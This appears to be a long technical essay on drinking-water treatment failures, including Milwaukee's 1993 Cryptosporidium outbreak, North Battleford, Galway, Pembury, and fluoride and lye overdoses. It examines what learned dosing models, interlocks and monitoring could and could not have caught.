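The figure of 403,000 cases comes from a telephone survey. Researchers dialled random numbers in Milwaukee and four surrounding counties, trying to reach 840 households, and 73% responded. Of the 1,663 people covered, 436 (26%) had reportedly had watery diarrhoea between 1 March and 28 April. The researchers subtracted 0.5% for the diarrhoea expected in normal times and applied the rest to the five counties' population of about 1.6 million. They also used the survey to estimate that 4,400 people were admitted to hospital. They attributed 69 deaths to the outbreak using death certificates, mostly among people with AIDS. *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Corso, Kramer and colleagues, 2003) put the cost of the illness at $96.2 million, two-thirds of it from lost work.

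The estimate is sensitive to the background rate, since each extra percentage point removes about 16,000 cases. Hunter and Syed (2001), in *Community surveys of self-reported diarrhoea can dramatically overestimate the size of outbreaks*, argued that people questioned after heavy press coverage report too much illness. They had surveyed four towns in an outbreak area in northwest England and four outside it, and the towns outside reported more diarrhoea. They concluded that the true size of the Milwaukee outbreak was between 1% and 10% of the estimate (roughly 4,000 to 40,000 people). Their second paper, *Community survey of self-reported gastroenteritis undertaken during an outbreak of cryptosporidiosis*, notes that laboratories confirmed only about 739 cases in Milwaukee.

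Some of the Milwaukee data support their suspicion. In homes served mainly by the northern plant, 26% of people reported diarrhoea, but the northern nursing homes, which logged cases as they happened, recorded no increase. Commuters who drank southern water at work may explain part of this gap, and faulty memory may explain the rest.

Their own estimate seems far too low, however. In homes served mainly by the southern plant, 52% reported diarrhoea. Even if all the diarrhoea reported in the north were false memory or ordinary illness, subtracting that rate would leave about a quarter of people in the south. The English outbreak had 308 confirmed cases among more than 1.2 million people, so its survey may have been too small to detect it. Later blood tests, which did not depend on memory, found antibodies to the parasite in 7% of children sampled in southern Milwaukee before the outbreak and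 about 80% of those sampled afterwards. Many of those children had no symptoms, so the tests cannot confirm 403,000 cases of diarrhoea, but they make it hard to believe that the outbreak was small.

### Where the parasite came from

Investigators first suspected slaughterhouses, human sewage and cattle along the rivers that flow into the harbour. Slaughterhouse waste was a plausible source because workers building soccer fields had found a sewer blocked with cattle entrails. Someone had wrongly connected a slaughterhouse floor drain to a storm sewer, and workers cleared the waste in early March.

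Genetic evidence suggests the parasites came from people instead. In *Genetic polymorphism among Cryptosporidium parvum isolates*, Peng, Xiao and colleagues (1997) examined parasites from four Milwaukee patients. All four belonged to a type that the team found only in humans, and the mice and calves fed Wisconsin parasites did not become infected. The team warned that four samples might not represent so large an outbreak. A later review, *Cryptosporidiosis*, reports that the human type also predominated in Milwaukee's wastewater.

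This makes sewage the likelier source, but nobody knows how it reached the intake. Keeping cattle away from the rivers would not have kept sewage out. The utility extended the southern intake 4,200 feet (about 1.3 km) further into the lake, out of the path of harbour water. It also stopped returning the dirty water from washing the filters to the start of treatment, a practice that may have brought trapped oocysts back into the plant.

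### Pembury, November and December 2025

Pembury's treatment works draws on springs and boreholes and is the only source for about 22,000 of South East Water's customers in and around Tunbridge Wells. The works had used the same coagulant for 20 years, but in late November 2025 the coagulant stopped working properly. The treated water fell below the required standard, and the company cut off the supply. Baker reports in *Regulator rebukes South East Water bosses over ‘sub-optimal’ treatment works* that 24,000 customers lost their supply for two weeks, including two hospitals, 19 care homes and a kidney treatment centre. Customers also received a boil water notice, which the company lifted on 12 December. The Drinking Water Inspectorate, the regulator for England and Wales, counts people instead of accounts and says up to 60,170 were affected.

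Both sides agree that coagulation failed. The inspectors found that aluminium from the coagulant was dissolving and ending up in the carbon filters. Washing the filters released it, so the tank for dirty wash water filled faster and later washes worked less well. About two weeks into the outage, the company switched to a coagulant with more sulphate, and the water returned to an acceptable standard.

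On 6 January 2026, the company's chief executive, David Hinton, told a committee of MPs about a change in pH, alkalinity and conductivity that the company "had not seen in 20 years" (transcript in Beyond the Vote, *Reforming the water sector*, 2026). Staff had first suspected the coagulant itself. Hinton attributed the change to low groundwater and considered the failure unforeseeable.

Marcus Rink, chief inspector of the Drinking Water Inspectorate, told the same hearing that there was "nothing unusual" about the water's chemistry. He thought the original coagulant would have been good enough in a better-run works. The Inspectorate's *South East Water, Tunbridge Wells investigation conclusion* (2026), published in April, called the loss of supply and the boil water notice "foreseeable and preventable" and blamed long-standing weaknesses in monitoring, maintenance and treatment. The Inspectorate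 put the company into a transformation programme, a measure for firms with serious or repeated failures.

The Inspectorate's conclusion includes no raw water measurements, so a reader cannot use it to check which side is right about the chemistry. The evidence about monitoring is easier to judge, and most of it counts against the company.

- The works had no electronic monitoring of coagulation, which Rink called "flying blind".
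- The Inspectorate had advised routine tests of whether the coagulant suited the water. The company missed the October test because a scientist was ill.
- Staff were on site for eight hours a day from Monday to Friday, about a quarter of the week. The MPs dated the start of the incident to 29 November, which was a Saturday.
- The company had failed to comply with a notice that the Inspectorate had issued under a 2024 reference.

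The company replied that round-the-clock staffing would have made no difference, because a central control room monitors all its works remotely at all hours. That argument is weak because people in a control room can respond only to the data they receive, and Pembury had no instruments monitoring coagulation.

The missed test might not have revealed the problem. An October test would have found nothing if the water changed suddenly in November, but it might well have revealed it if the works had been running poorly for months, as Rink testified. Even on Hinton's account, the company could have prepared for a coagulant failure without foreseeing its cause. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, he conceded that keeping alternative coagulants on site would have prevented the incident.

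In June 2026 the regulator, the Drinking Water Inspectorate, issued a legally binding order, *South East Water Limited* (2026). It requires monthly jar tests, backup for critical dosing equipment, and coagulant dosing that automatically follows the flow. By the end of June 2027 the company must also have instruments that continuously measure pH, turbidity, temperature and conductivity in the raw water, and pH, turbidity and aluminium after the flotation stage and again after the carbon filters.

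If the company is right about the cause, these instruments matter more than the automatic dosing, because dosing in proportion to the flow would have kept adding the same ineffective chemical. An aluminium meter after flotation would have shown that the coagulant was dissolving, whichever side is right.

### What a learned dose model would have done

Neither plant had a learned model, so any view of how one would have performed is a judgement from the records. A model can only learn from conditions and chemicals that appear in its training data.

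| | Milwaukee | Pembury, on the company's account | Pembury, on the Inspectorate's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the records held | Years of alum; six months of polyaluminium chloride, with no spring melt | 20 years of one coagulant in steady water | Months or more of poor dosing |
| What was new | The chemical, then the weather | The water's chemistry | Perhaps nothing |
| Likely output | A dose based on the wrong chemical or season | A normal dose, or a higher one | The same poor dose |

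At Milwaukee, a model trained on data from before the plant changed coagulants in September 1992 would have learned only from alum doses, which are little guide to dosing another chemical. A model trained on data from after the change would have copied the choices of staff who were still learning to use the new coagulant, and it too would have been useless once the plant returned to alum on 2 April.

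A dosing model like K-water's would probably have had misleading inputs at Milwaukee too. K-water's software uses the turbidity and temperature of the source water to choose its dose, but the investigators found no correlation between either of these in the lake water and the turbidity of the southern plant's treated water. A model that relied on them could have recommended an ordinary dose with no sign that anything was wrong. A working streaming current monitor would have given the model better information, but the staff would have had the same information.

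At Pembury a model would have had few live readings. If it had raised the dose in response to cloudy water, it might have made matters worse, because the coagulant was dissolving and more of it would have put more aluminium into the carbon filters and filled the wash-water tank faster. The model also could not have recommended the remedy, a different chemical, because its records contained only one.

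A designer can reduce this danger by having separate software check how much the current water differs from anything in the training data. The simplest method is to check each measurement against its past range, but this misses new combinations of values. Suppose a plant has recorded pH from 7.0 to 8.0 and alkalinity from 40 to 120 mg/L, and low alkalinity has always come with low pH. Water with a pH of 7.9 and an alkalinity of 45 mg/L is within both ranges but unlike any water the plant has treated. Measuring the distance to the most similar past readings would detect it. The check should also treat a change of coagulant, or even of supplier, as unfamiliar until staff have run jar tests.

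When the check finds unfamiliar water, the software should stop choosing the dose and call someone who can run a jar test. Holding the last dose is safe only for a short time, because that dose was right for the old water. The filters also need their own turbidity shutdown, because a model can be wrong about familiar water too.

### Prediction without control at Drayton Valley

Real tests of learned models on later, different conditions are rare in water treatment. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, ran one with data from a small trial unit at the treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, which filters water through membranes. They had more than two years of records, from 2022 to 2024, with 480 sensor channels sampled every second, and kept 142 inputs after removing channels that were constant or consistently missing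 data.

The software forecast three signals, the pressure at the membrane and the temperature and turbidity of the incoming water, but did not control anything. Each forecast was a weighted sum of future readings, in which a reading *k* steps further ahead had γ^*k* times the weight. For the one-week dataset γ was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, or under two minutes at one reading a second. Coagulant takes hours to show its effect, so good forecasts at this range would not solve the dosing problem.

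The researchers were mainly testing a way to tune such software before it goes live. A learning program has settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate, which determines how strongly each new reading changes the model. Because trying out settings on a working plant is risky, the team built simulations of the plant from its records. They then checked whether the settings that did best in the simulations also did best on real data not used to build the simulations.

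Two of the imitations were neural networks, whose simulated readings tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps. Two others found the most similar moments in the records and replayed what had happened next. These gave realistic membrane pressures for 30,000 steps and generally ranked the learning rates correctly, though they were less accurate for the other signals. The replay method stays realistic because it never goes beyond its records, but this is a weakness in an emergency. If the plant received water unlike any it had treated, the method would still replay what had happened with earlier water.

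The team then tested on data that began one week, one month and three months after the training period, in April, May and July 2023. They compared a replay model built from a full year of records with one built from a single week, scoring each by the distance between its simulated readings and the real ones. Using the full year reduced the distance for temperature from 910 to 782 on one version of the measure, but increased it for turbidity from 155 to 195. Results for pressure were mixed. Over these few months of ordinary operation, more history did not reliably produce better simulations.

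They also trained a predictor on six months of records and let it keep learning from the later data. In April it did well with a very low learning rate, so it hardly changed. By July the lowest rates did noticeably worse, because the plant had drifted and the predictor needed to adapt. The imitation plant showed the same general need to adapt but could not simulate the particular changes of a given month. Starting its simulations from moments that resembled the test month made little difference, even though the team chose those moments using readings from the test month itself, which nobody could do in advance.

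The study covers one trial unit and three signals, with no chemical doses. Its three test months may not have included anything like Milwaukee's spring or a change of coagulant. It gives a rough idea of how quickly such a model goes out of date, since a predictor that barely updated was already falling behind after three months. Letting the model keep learning brings a different risk, because software that was still learning at Milwaukee in late March 1993 would have adjusted to a plant that was letting the parasite through, treating 1.7 NTU as more normal with every reading.

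## Keeping filters working against Cryptosporidium: Canada, Ireland and the UK

Filters can let parasites through even when the coagulant dose is right, such as just after staff wash or restart them. Because chlorine barely affects *Cryptosporidium*, a traditional plant has nothing after the filters to stop it. In 2001 the city of North Battleford, Saskatchewan, ran its river water plant for five weeks with a settling tank that had stopped working after a repair, and thousands of people fell ill.

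### How a filter lets parasites through

A filter works in cycles. Water flows down through the bed for a day or more, and then staff backwash the filter by pumping clean water upwards to lift the grains and flush out the dirt.

A filter performs worst just after backwashing. Some dirty wash water remains in and above the bed, and clean grains catch particles less well than grains with a thin coating of floc. Turbidity rises for up to an hour while the coating builds up, a period called ripening. Plants should send this water to waste until turbidity falls, but some lack the pipe and valve to do so.

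Late in the filter cycle, trapped dirt narrows the gaps between the grains, so the water speeds up and tears particles loose, which is called breakthrough. A sudden change in flow can do this at any point in the cycle. If a plant with four filters takes one out for washing, each of the other three must carry a third more water. Restarting a stopped filter takes it from no flow to full flow, so good practice is to backwash it first or send its first water to waste.

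Many plants save water by returning the water used to wash filters to the start of treatment. If a filter has collected oocysts for 48 hours and the plant returns its wash water within one hour, treatment receives up to 48 hours' worth of oocysts in that hour, on top of the normal load. Letting the wash water settle first and returning it slowly reduces the surge.

Bypass means that some water goes around the filters because a valve leaks or staff open one. If filters achieve 3-log removal but just 1% of the flow bypasses them, about 1 oocyst in 91 gets through instead of 1 in 1,000.

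### Which readings count as warnings

Turbidity after the filters is the main warning available to operators. US rules for conventional plants include the following limits.

| Turbidity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.1 NTU or less | A common target for a well-run filter, though not a legal limit |
| 0.3 NTU | The combined water from all filters must meet this in 95% of each month's readings |
| 0.5 NTU | The plant must report a filter that is still above this four hours after it returns to service |
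| 1 NTU | The combined water must never exceed this, and the plant must report any filter that does so in two readings 15 minutes apart |

Each filter needs its own turbidity meter because mixing the filtered water can hide a failing filter. Suppose four filters have equal flow, and three produce water at 0.08 NTU while the fourth produces 0.90 NTU. The combined water reads 0.285 NTU, which is under the 0.3 NTU limit. If the three good filters achieve 3-log removal and the bad one only 1-log, about 1 oocyst in 39 gets through overall.

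Meeting the limits is also weak evidence of how much the plant has removed. A plant producing filtered water at 0.3 NTU has removed 99% of the turbidity if the river was at 30 NTU, but only 90% if it was at 3 NTU. A clear river can still carry sewage, so a plant can meet its turbidity limit while removing few parasites.

### North Battleford, March and April 2001

North Battleford had about 14,000 residents and two water plants. A groundwater plant ran continuously and supplied 55% to 75% of the city's water. A plant on the North Saskatchewan River supplied the rest, running 8 to 16 hours a day when in use. The river plant's intake was 3.5 km downstream of the city's sewage works. *Cryptosporidium Outbreak (Water Treatment Failure)* (Jameson, Hung and colleagues, 2008) summarises the findings of the provincial inquiry under Robert Laing, including a 1992 dye test that showed the effluent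 passing close to the intake.

The river plant settled particles out of its water in a solids contact unit, a tank that keeps a layer of old floc suspended in the water. New particles stick to this layer, called the sludge blanket, and settle far faster than they would alone. When staff shut the tank down, they usually left some sludge in it for the restart. But on 20 March 2001 they drained and cleaned it completely to repair a crack in the floor.

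Staff refilled the tank late that afternoon. According to the Safe Drinking Water Foundation's *North Battleford Case Study*, a night employee had instructions to run the water to waste until turbidity was below 5 NTU and free chlorine had reached 2.0 mg/L. After about three and a half hours the readings were 2.29 NTU and 2.15 mg/L, so he sent the water on towards the town. After earlier shutdowns, staff had run the water to waste for 10 hours to a day and a half.

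The employee followed his instructions, and software programmed with the same two limits would also have opened the valve. But meeting those limits could not show whether the tank was working, because chlorine has nothing to do with settling and a clear enough river would have met the turbidity limit without treatment.

The sludge blanket did not form. Staff raised the doses of coagulant and polymer without success, and at times the water left the tank cloudier than it had entered. The filters clogged quickly and needed backwashing more often, but staff did not discard the wash water or the ripening water. Jameson and colleagues write that particles shaken loose from the filters went into the tanks of finished water. The plant measured turbidity only after mixing water from its two pairs of filters, although a consultant had reported years earlier that one pair performed worse. The plant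 manager knew about the settling problem and approved the purchase of bentonite, a clay that helps floc to form. Solids did not settle properly in the tank until 24 April.

Turbidity readings alone would have been a poor guide. The Safe Drinking Water Foundation counts 13 days above 0.3 NTU, 9 of them above 0.5 NTU, in the 36 days from 20 March to 24 April, so a shutdown at 0.3 NTU would have left the plant running on most days. Percent settling, which measures how much floc settles out of a sample from the tank, was a better signal. It was normally 10% to 20% and stayed too low for the whole period.

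### Five weeks before anyone warned the public

The city told neither the health district nor the province's environment department about the problem. The health district received its first report of cryptosporidiosis on 4 April and its second a day later. A family doctor then noticed that a pharmacy was selling unusual amounts of diarrhoea medicine. On 24 April a health inspector asked the city's director of public works whether anything was wrong with the water. The director mentioned the difficulty with the floc but said it was not a safety concern. The province recommended a precautionary advisory the next day, and a boil water order followed on 26 April and lasted until 25 July.

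*Waterborne cryptosporidiosis outbreak, North Battleford, Saskatchewan, spring 2001* (Stirling, Aramini and colleagues, 2001) reports Health Canada's investigation. An estimated 5,800 to 7,100 residents of North Battleford and the neighbouring town of Battleford fell ill, and laboratories confirmed 275 cases, including visitors. Fifty people went into hospital and nobody died. Illness peaked on 13 April, 12 days before the advisory. The two checks that mattered most at Walkerton, bacterial tests and chlorine residuals in the pipes, gave no warning because their results were normal throughout.

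The city disputed that its water was responsible, because some people had fallen ill on or shortly before 20 March. A few earlier cases prove little, since the city had recorded isolated ones between 1994 and 1998. The researchers counted only illness that began after 20 March, so the fact that their cases followed the repair is weak evidence against the city. The rest of the evidence does not depend on that definition. Three pharmacies sold about five times as much diarrhoea medicine in late March and early April as earlier in the year, and the two with records for 2000 had seen no such rise that spring. People in the southeast, where the river plant's water entered the network, were two to four times as likely to fall ill as those in the northwest. The investigators also found oocysts in the plant's treated water.

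Eleven of 12 patient samples contained the human type of the parasite, and the twelfth gave no result, so the city's sewage is the most likely source. The hazard was permanent, but the broken settling tank allowed it to cause an outbreak.

The Government of Saskatchewan's *North Battleford Water Inquiry* lists Laing's 28 recommendations with the province's replies. Laing asked the city to adopt a written policy that put water quality above quantity, to let the plant manager report safety concerns directly to the council, and to install a SCADA system within six months. He also asked whether the city had enough storage to avoid running the river plant for short periods, since every stop means another restart. The province accepted that it should inspect plants regularly, as nobody had physically inspected this one since 1991.

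The city added ultraviolet units, monitoring points after the filters, and valves and pipes for running water to waste. Its new procedures require the plant to shut down or run to waste whenever sewage bypasses treatment upstream, chlorination fails, the solids contact unit malfunctions or turbidity exceeds 0.3 NTU. The rule on solids contact unit malfunctions would have applied from the first evening.

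### Galway, 2007

Galway's failure differed because one of its plants had no adequate barrier against *Cryptosporidium*. The city and much of the surrounding county drank water from Lough Corrib, a large lake. In 2005 a risk assessment had rated the city's supply at "very high risk" of contamination with the parasite. An official of Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later said that the city's older waterworks, at Terryland, could not have kept the parasite from reaching consumers, according to The Irish Times' *EPA warns about infection threat to water supplies*.

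The warning in Galway came from patients, when laboratory staff noticed more cases of cryptosporidiosis than usual from late February. The health service issued a boil water notice on 15 March. Tests identified *Cryptosporidium hominis*, the type associated with human sewage. In the argument that followed the notice, the environment minister claimed that €21.5 million allocated to upgrade the city's waterworks had not been drawn down, according to the Irish Times' *How the crisis unfolded since March*.

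The notice lasted 158 days and affected about 120,000 people, according to *Economic Assessment of Waterborne Outbreak of Cryptosporidiosis*. That paper reports 242 confirmed cases, while Ireland's disease surveillance centre, HPSC, reports 304. Both figures are surely too low, because most people with diarrhoea never have a laboratory test.

The notice lasted so long because no adjustment could make the old plants safe. The authorities would lift it only when illness had returned to its normal level and each plant had effective treatment. The county's Luimnagh plant met these conditions before the city's Terryland works did, according to *Water Contamination*, Galway County Council's information for residents. The authorities eventually closed two old plants and upgraded two newer ones. The EPA directed the city to install ultraviolet treatment at the newer Terryland plant (Buckplanning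 2007, a blog that reposted a press report).

A later study estimated that the outbreak cost €19 million and that adequate treatment would have cost €1.6 million (barfblog's *739 sickened in 2007*). Its claim that each euro spent on treatment would have saved €11 assumes that an outbreak was certain. Leaving out running costs, the treatment was worth buying if the chance of such an outbreak over the treatment's lifetime was above about 1 in 12. The purchase is easy to justify for a plant already rated at very high risk.

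### What the UK required, and then relaxed

Continuous testing for the parasite is another possible safeguard, and the UK made it compulsory after an outbreak in Torbay, Devon, in 1995. Laboratories confirmed 575 cases. The prosecution of South West Water failed because the court would not admit the epidemiological evidence linking the illness to the water. The government responded by creating an offence that did not require proof of illness. From 1999, companies had to sample treated water continuously at works with a significant risk of contamination, and to keep the average below one oocyst in 10 litres.

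That limit was a check on how well treatment was working, not a guarantee of safe water. If 60,000 people each drink a litre a day of water at a tenth of the limit, together they swallow about 600 oocysts a day, any one of which could cause an infection. In 2005, an outbreak in north-west Wales with more than 200 confirmed cases came from a treatment works whose counts had stayed below the limit. The company installed ultraviolet treatment there.

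England dropped the limit and the compulsory sampling in 2007. Companies instead had to assess the risk at each source and design and run treatment to deal with it. The change also removed an obstacle to using ultraviolet light, which makes oocysts harmless but leaves them intact, so laboratories would still have counted them towards the limit.

In June 2008, Anglian Water's own routine tests found oocysts at Pitsford, near Northampton, and the company told about 250,000 people to boil their water. A rabbit had got into a tank of filtered water and died there. Genetic typing linked 23 patients to the rabbit's strain. Turbidity meters on the filters could not have detected this, because the contamination entered downstream of them. Sampling results take a day or more, which is too slow for controlling a filter, but sampling can reveal a contamination route that nobody thought to monitor.

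In May 2024, Cryptosporidium entered the water supply of Brixham, Devon, downstream of the treatment works. South West Water identified a damaged air valve on a pipe in a field as the probable route. Around 17,000 homes and businesses received a boil water notice, which lasted eight weeks for some, and the outbreak had more than 100 confirmed cases. The Drinking Water Inspectorate opened an investigation that year. The remedy included adding filters and ultraviolet units at the reservoirs that fed the town.

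### Ultraviolet light as a second barrier

Ultraviolet light damages the parasite's DNA so that it cannot multiply inside a person. The dose is the light's intensity multiplied by the exposure time. In the US tables, a dose of 12 millijoules per square centimetre, which takes only seconds to deliver, gives 3-log inactivation of *Cryptosporidium*. Some viruses need a dose more than ten times as high, so plants also use chlorine.

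An ultraviolet unit also fails differently from a filter, since its lamps stay on despite a coagulant mistake or a missing sludge blanket. The two barriers are not fully independent, however, because cloudy or coloured water absorbs light and particles can shield an oocyst. The lamps also age, and the glass sleeves around them get dirty.

Short power dips are a particular problem because some ultraviolet lamps have to cool before they can restart. If the lamps are out for five minutes in a plant treating 1,000 cubic metres an hour, about 83 cubic metres pass without ultraviolet treatment unless an interlock closes the outlet valve. Ultraviolet treatment would probably have greatly reduced the North Battleford outbreak, but the plant's settling tank would still not have worked.

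### Rules for software that runs filters

Software that runs a plant should treat maintenance as a separate operating state. When staff drain a tank or open a filter, the controller should stop adjusting that stage, and an interlock should keep its outlet to the town closed. A learned model is of little use here, because North Battleford's staff usually kept sludge in the tank, so a model trained on their records would have had few examples, if any, of a restart from empty. Training data should also exclude readings from idle stages, because a turbidity meter in a drained pipe measures air or stale water.

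After maintenance, a treatment stage should always go through a restart state in which its water goes to waste. It should be allowed back into service only when there is evidence that it is working. The table applies such conditions to North Battleford, and its time limits are only illustrative.

| Condition for returning to service | North Battleford in 2001 |
|---|---|
| Percent settling back in its normal range for several samples in a row | Not met for five weeks |
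| Water leaves the tank much clearer than it entered | Not met; sometimes it was cloudier |
| Each filter, running to waste, stays below 0.3 NTU for 30 minutes | Could not be checked; no separate readings |
| A qualified person who has seen these results approves the change | A night employee applied two limits that did not test settling |
| If the conditions are not met within 24 hours, the plant stays off and the regulator hears of it | The plant ran daily; the regulator heard after 36 days |

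The last condition matters because staff may otherwise keep trying remedies while the plant runs. A program that raised the coagulant dose every day to try to settle the tank would have done the same.

An ordinary backwash needs a shorter version of these checks, with each filter running to waste until its own meter shows that ripening is over. The software should also be limited in how often it can stop and start a filter. K-water's filter schedule accounts for the electricity price, and a program rewarded for buying cheap power could restart filters every day.

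The software should not be able to lift these conditions on the grounds that the town needs water. When a tank is running low, demand is at its highest and an operator is most tempted to send water on early. Keeping the river plant shut would have cut North Battleford's supply by between a quarter and nearly half, but the groundwater plant was still working. A controller could have sent a request for restrictions on water use, drawn on storage and run the wells at full capacity.

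Refusing to supply water can also cause harm. Hospitals and fire crews need water, and if the pressure in the mains falls too far, dirty water can leak in. Supplying poorly filtered water under a boil water notice may sometimes be the lesser harm. A named person at the utility should make that decision with the health authority, and the override should alert both as it takes effect, so that the town gets the notice before the water arrives.

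## Limiting how much chemical the equipment can add

The outbreaks so far began with contamination that treatment should have stopped. Dosing equipment can also make clean water dangerous by adding too much of a chemical, and automatic dosing can do this by itself. Such overdoses appear to be uncommon. Excess fluoride or sodium hydroxide caused 19 of Craun's 733 outbreaks. CDC's *Surveillance for Waterborne Disease Outbreaks*, covering 1991 and 1992, lists two chemical poisonings among 34 drinking water outbreaks, one of them from nitrate in a private well. Penman, Brackin and Embrey, in *Outbreak of Acute Fluoride Poisoning Caused by a Fluoride Overfeed, Mississippi, 1993*, knew of only four earlier published reports of a community poisoned by its own fluoridation equipment. Like the other collections, these lists leave out near misses.

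### How a pump at its normal speed can poison people

Engineers calculate the dose with a mass balance:

concentration = feed rate × chemical strength ÷ water flow

Suppose a well pumps 200 cubic metres of water an hour, and the plant adds a solution containing 200 grams of fluoride per litre. A dosing pump that delivers 0.7 litres an hour adds 140 grams of fluoride an hour, which gives 0.7 mg/L, a normal level for protecting teeth. If the flow falls to 20 cubic metres an hour and the dosing pump keeps running at the same speed, the concentration rises to 7 mg/L, above the US legal limit of 4 mg/L.

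If the water stops completely, the formula no longer works because it divides by zero. The chemical then collects in the water around the injection point, and its concentration is the total amount added divided by the volume of that water. After ten hours the pump has added 1,400 grams. In 10 cubic metres of water, that is 140 mg/L, 200 times the intended dose, even though the pump ran no faster than usual. When the well restarts, most of the chemical goes to the first customers.

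A flow-proportional controller would keep adding chemical at the rate for a flow of 200 if its flow signal froze at that value when the water stopped. An analyser further down the pipe would give no warning overnight, because no new water would reach it.

*The Safety of Fluoride Compounds and Their Effect on the Human Body*, a review, puts the probably toxic dose at 5 milligrams of fluoride per kilogram of body weight. A child weighing 10 kilograms would reach it by drinking just over a third of a litre of water at 140 mg/L. Penman and colleagues cite a much smaller dose for nausea, 5 to 9 milligrams in total, which is a few mouthfuls of the same water.

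### Sandy, Utah, 2019

A well in the city of Sandy closely resembled this example. According to Deseret News (2020), the Paradise Valley well had not run since July 2016, yet its tank still held fluoride as a strong acid, and its dosing pump still had power. Cooper and Wikstrom (2019), lawyers the city hired to examine its response, give the timeline in *Investigation Report*.

On 19 December 2018 staff replaced the well's controller and left the dosing pump in "hand", a manual calibration setting that lets the pump run even when no water is flowing. The pump started at about 6 p.m. on 5 February 2019. The SCADA system recorded the tank getting lighter, but it had no alarm for the dosing pump turning on. Nobody checked the well the next day because of a snowstorm. The first complaint came at 4.47 that afternoon, and an employee suggested that the caller's water softener was to blame, but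 the caller did not have one.

By the morning of 7 February, several households had reported foul-tasting water and vomiting. An operator confirmed on the SCADA screen that the well was off, but the screen did not show the dosing pump. At 1.47 p.m. a compliance officer opened the well house door, heard the pump running and unplugged it. The pump had run for almost 44 hours and added 140 pounds (64 kg) of acid, about 14 gallons.

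The city first blamed a power failure, but the electricity company had reported none in the area. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *New report investigates causes, response to Sandy over-fluoridation incident last year* (2020), an engineering firm later found that a safety switch that detects water flow had raised an alarm, which was keeping the pump off. When someone cleared a separate communication alarm at the well house, the flow alarm cleared too and the pump started. The Tribune calls the switch faulty, while Deseret News says the engineers found no sign of a fault in it. Whether or not the switch was faulty, resetting an alarm removed the safeguard. An interlock should check for flow directly and keep the pump off until water moves, even if someone clears the alarm.

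Fluoride in some samples was nearly 40 times the federal limit, or roughly 150 mg/L (KSL's *Sandy hit with 3 drinking water violations*). The acid also corroded pipes in some homes. State officials counted 239 people who might have been exposed, and the city, which first warned about 50 homes, had to widen the affected area twice (KSL's *Report shows 239 people sickened in Utah fluoride overfeed; investigation continuing*). The order not to drink the water came on 16 February, 11 days after the pump started.

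Simple monitoring software could have caught this from data the city already had. The tank lost about 3.2 pounds an hour. An alarm set to sound if the tank lost 5 pounds while the well was off would have sounded before 8 p.m. on the first evening.

### Other ways the excess gets in

Too much sodium hydroxide, or lye, burns skin. In Spencer, Massachusetts, residents began calling the police at about 6.30 a.m. on 25 April 2007 to report burning and rashes after showering (WBUR, *Spencer Water Contaminated*, 2007). At least 93 people went to hospital, according to UPI (2007). Both reports attribute the incident to a malfunction at the treatment plant but don't explain it.

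The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection later published *Emergency Report Form 1* (2008), a model incident report for an invented town, which may or may not draw on Spencer. In it, a worker leaves the sodium hydroxide pump in manual after maintenance, and it keeps feeding after the water pumps stop for the night. The high-pH alarm works, but nobody has connected the device that should telephone an operator. The first customers of the morning receive water above pH 12, a level that requires at least 400 mg/L of sodium hydroxide.

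In June 2021 in Oxford, in the same state, a faulty valve let too much potassium hydroxide into the water, and the pH reached 11 instead of the usual 7 to 7.5. The company learned of the problem when a customer complained of "slippery" water and a rash (WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation*).

Chemical can also flow with the pump switched off. In the Mississippi town that Penman and colleagues studied, a plant shut down for maintenance on 29 July 1993 with its 20,000-gallon reservoir full. Over the next 12 days, fluoride solution siphoned into the reservoir from the tank beside it. This happened only because a spring was missing from the valve meant to prevent siphoning and the feed line opened below the level of the solution in the tank. The town's other plant also lacked the spring, but its line opened higher up, and no solution siphoned until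 the investigators lowered the line.

Workers then pumped about 8,000 gallons of the reservoir into the town instead of discarding it. That evening 34 of the 62 people who visited a pizza restaurant fell ill. The investigators estimated that 80 pounds of sodium fluoride, which is 45% fluoride, had dissolved into the reservoir:

80 lb × 0.45 = 36 lb = 16,330 g; 16,330 g ÷ 75,700 litres = 216 mg/L

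The mass balance explains the outbreak well, since a resident's tap sample contained 200 mg/L. The siphon needed to carry only about 52 millilitres a minute. A controller could not have stopped it by turning the pump down, because the pump was already off. Staff can prevent siphoning by fitting two anti-siphon valves and taking them apart for inspection every year, as the federal guidance that Penman and colleagues cite recommends.

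The worst fluoride overdose in these sources was in Hooper Bay, a Yup'ik village in Alaska. In the spring of 1992, a 41-year-old man died and dozens of people fell ill after drinking from a village well (Anchorage Daily News (1992)). The CDC's record of what is almost certainly the same event lists 262 people ill and attributes the overdose to badly installed equipment and poor monitoring. It puts the fluoride at 12 times the recommended level, or at most about 14 mg/L, whereas the review of fluoride safety reports 150 mg/L and 296 people poisoned. The higher concentration is much more consistent with a death, because a 70-kilogram man would have to drink 25 litres at 14 mg/L to reach the probably toxic dose, but only 2.3 litres at 150 mg/L.

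On 6 July 1988, a relief driver emptied 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate solution into the wrong tank at the unstaffed Lowermoor works, which supplied about 20,000 people in the Camelford area of Cornwall. The chemical contaminated water that had already been treated. Aluminium reached 620 mg/L, against a limit of 0.2 mg/L, and the water authority did not tell the public what had happened until 22 July. At the usual strength of about 4% aluminium, diluting that load to the limit would have taken about 4 million cubic metres of water. A government advisory committee concluded in 2013 that lasting harm was unlikely, but some residents dispute this. Locks and hose couplings that differ for each chemical would make this mistake much harder. Software can help a little by raising an alarm when a delivery is due and the level in the right tank does not rise.

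None of these incidents began with a false low reading from a sensor, probably because few of the plants set the dose from sensor readings. Closed-loop control makes this kind of failure more likely. A stuck pH probe or a blocked chlorine analyser would cause a feedback controller to set the wrong dose.

### Physical limits, strongest first

A software limit works only while the software and its sensors are working, so the designer should begin with limits that don't depend on either.

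| Cause | Small day tank | Pump size | Flow interlock | Two sensors that must agree | High-dose shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost flow signal | Caps the total | Caps the rate | Stops it | Stops it if one is right | Acts only once water moves |
| Siphoning | Caps the total | No effect | No effect | Tank level can reveal it | Acts only once water moves |
| False low reading | Caps the total | Caps the dose | No effect; water is flowing | Stops it | Stops it if it has its own sensor |
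| Wrong delivery | No effect | No effect | No effect | May reveal it | Stops it if the sensor is downstream |
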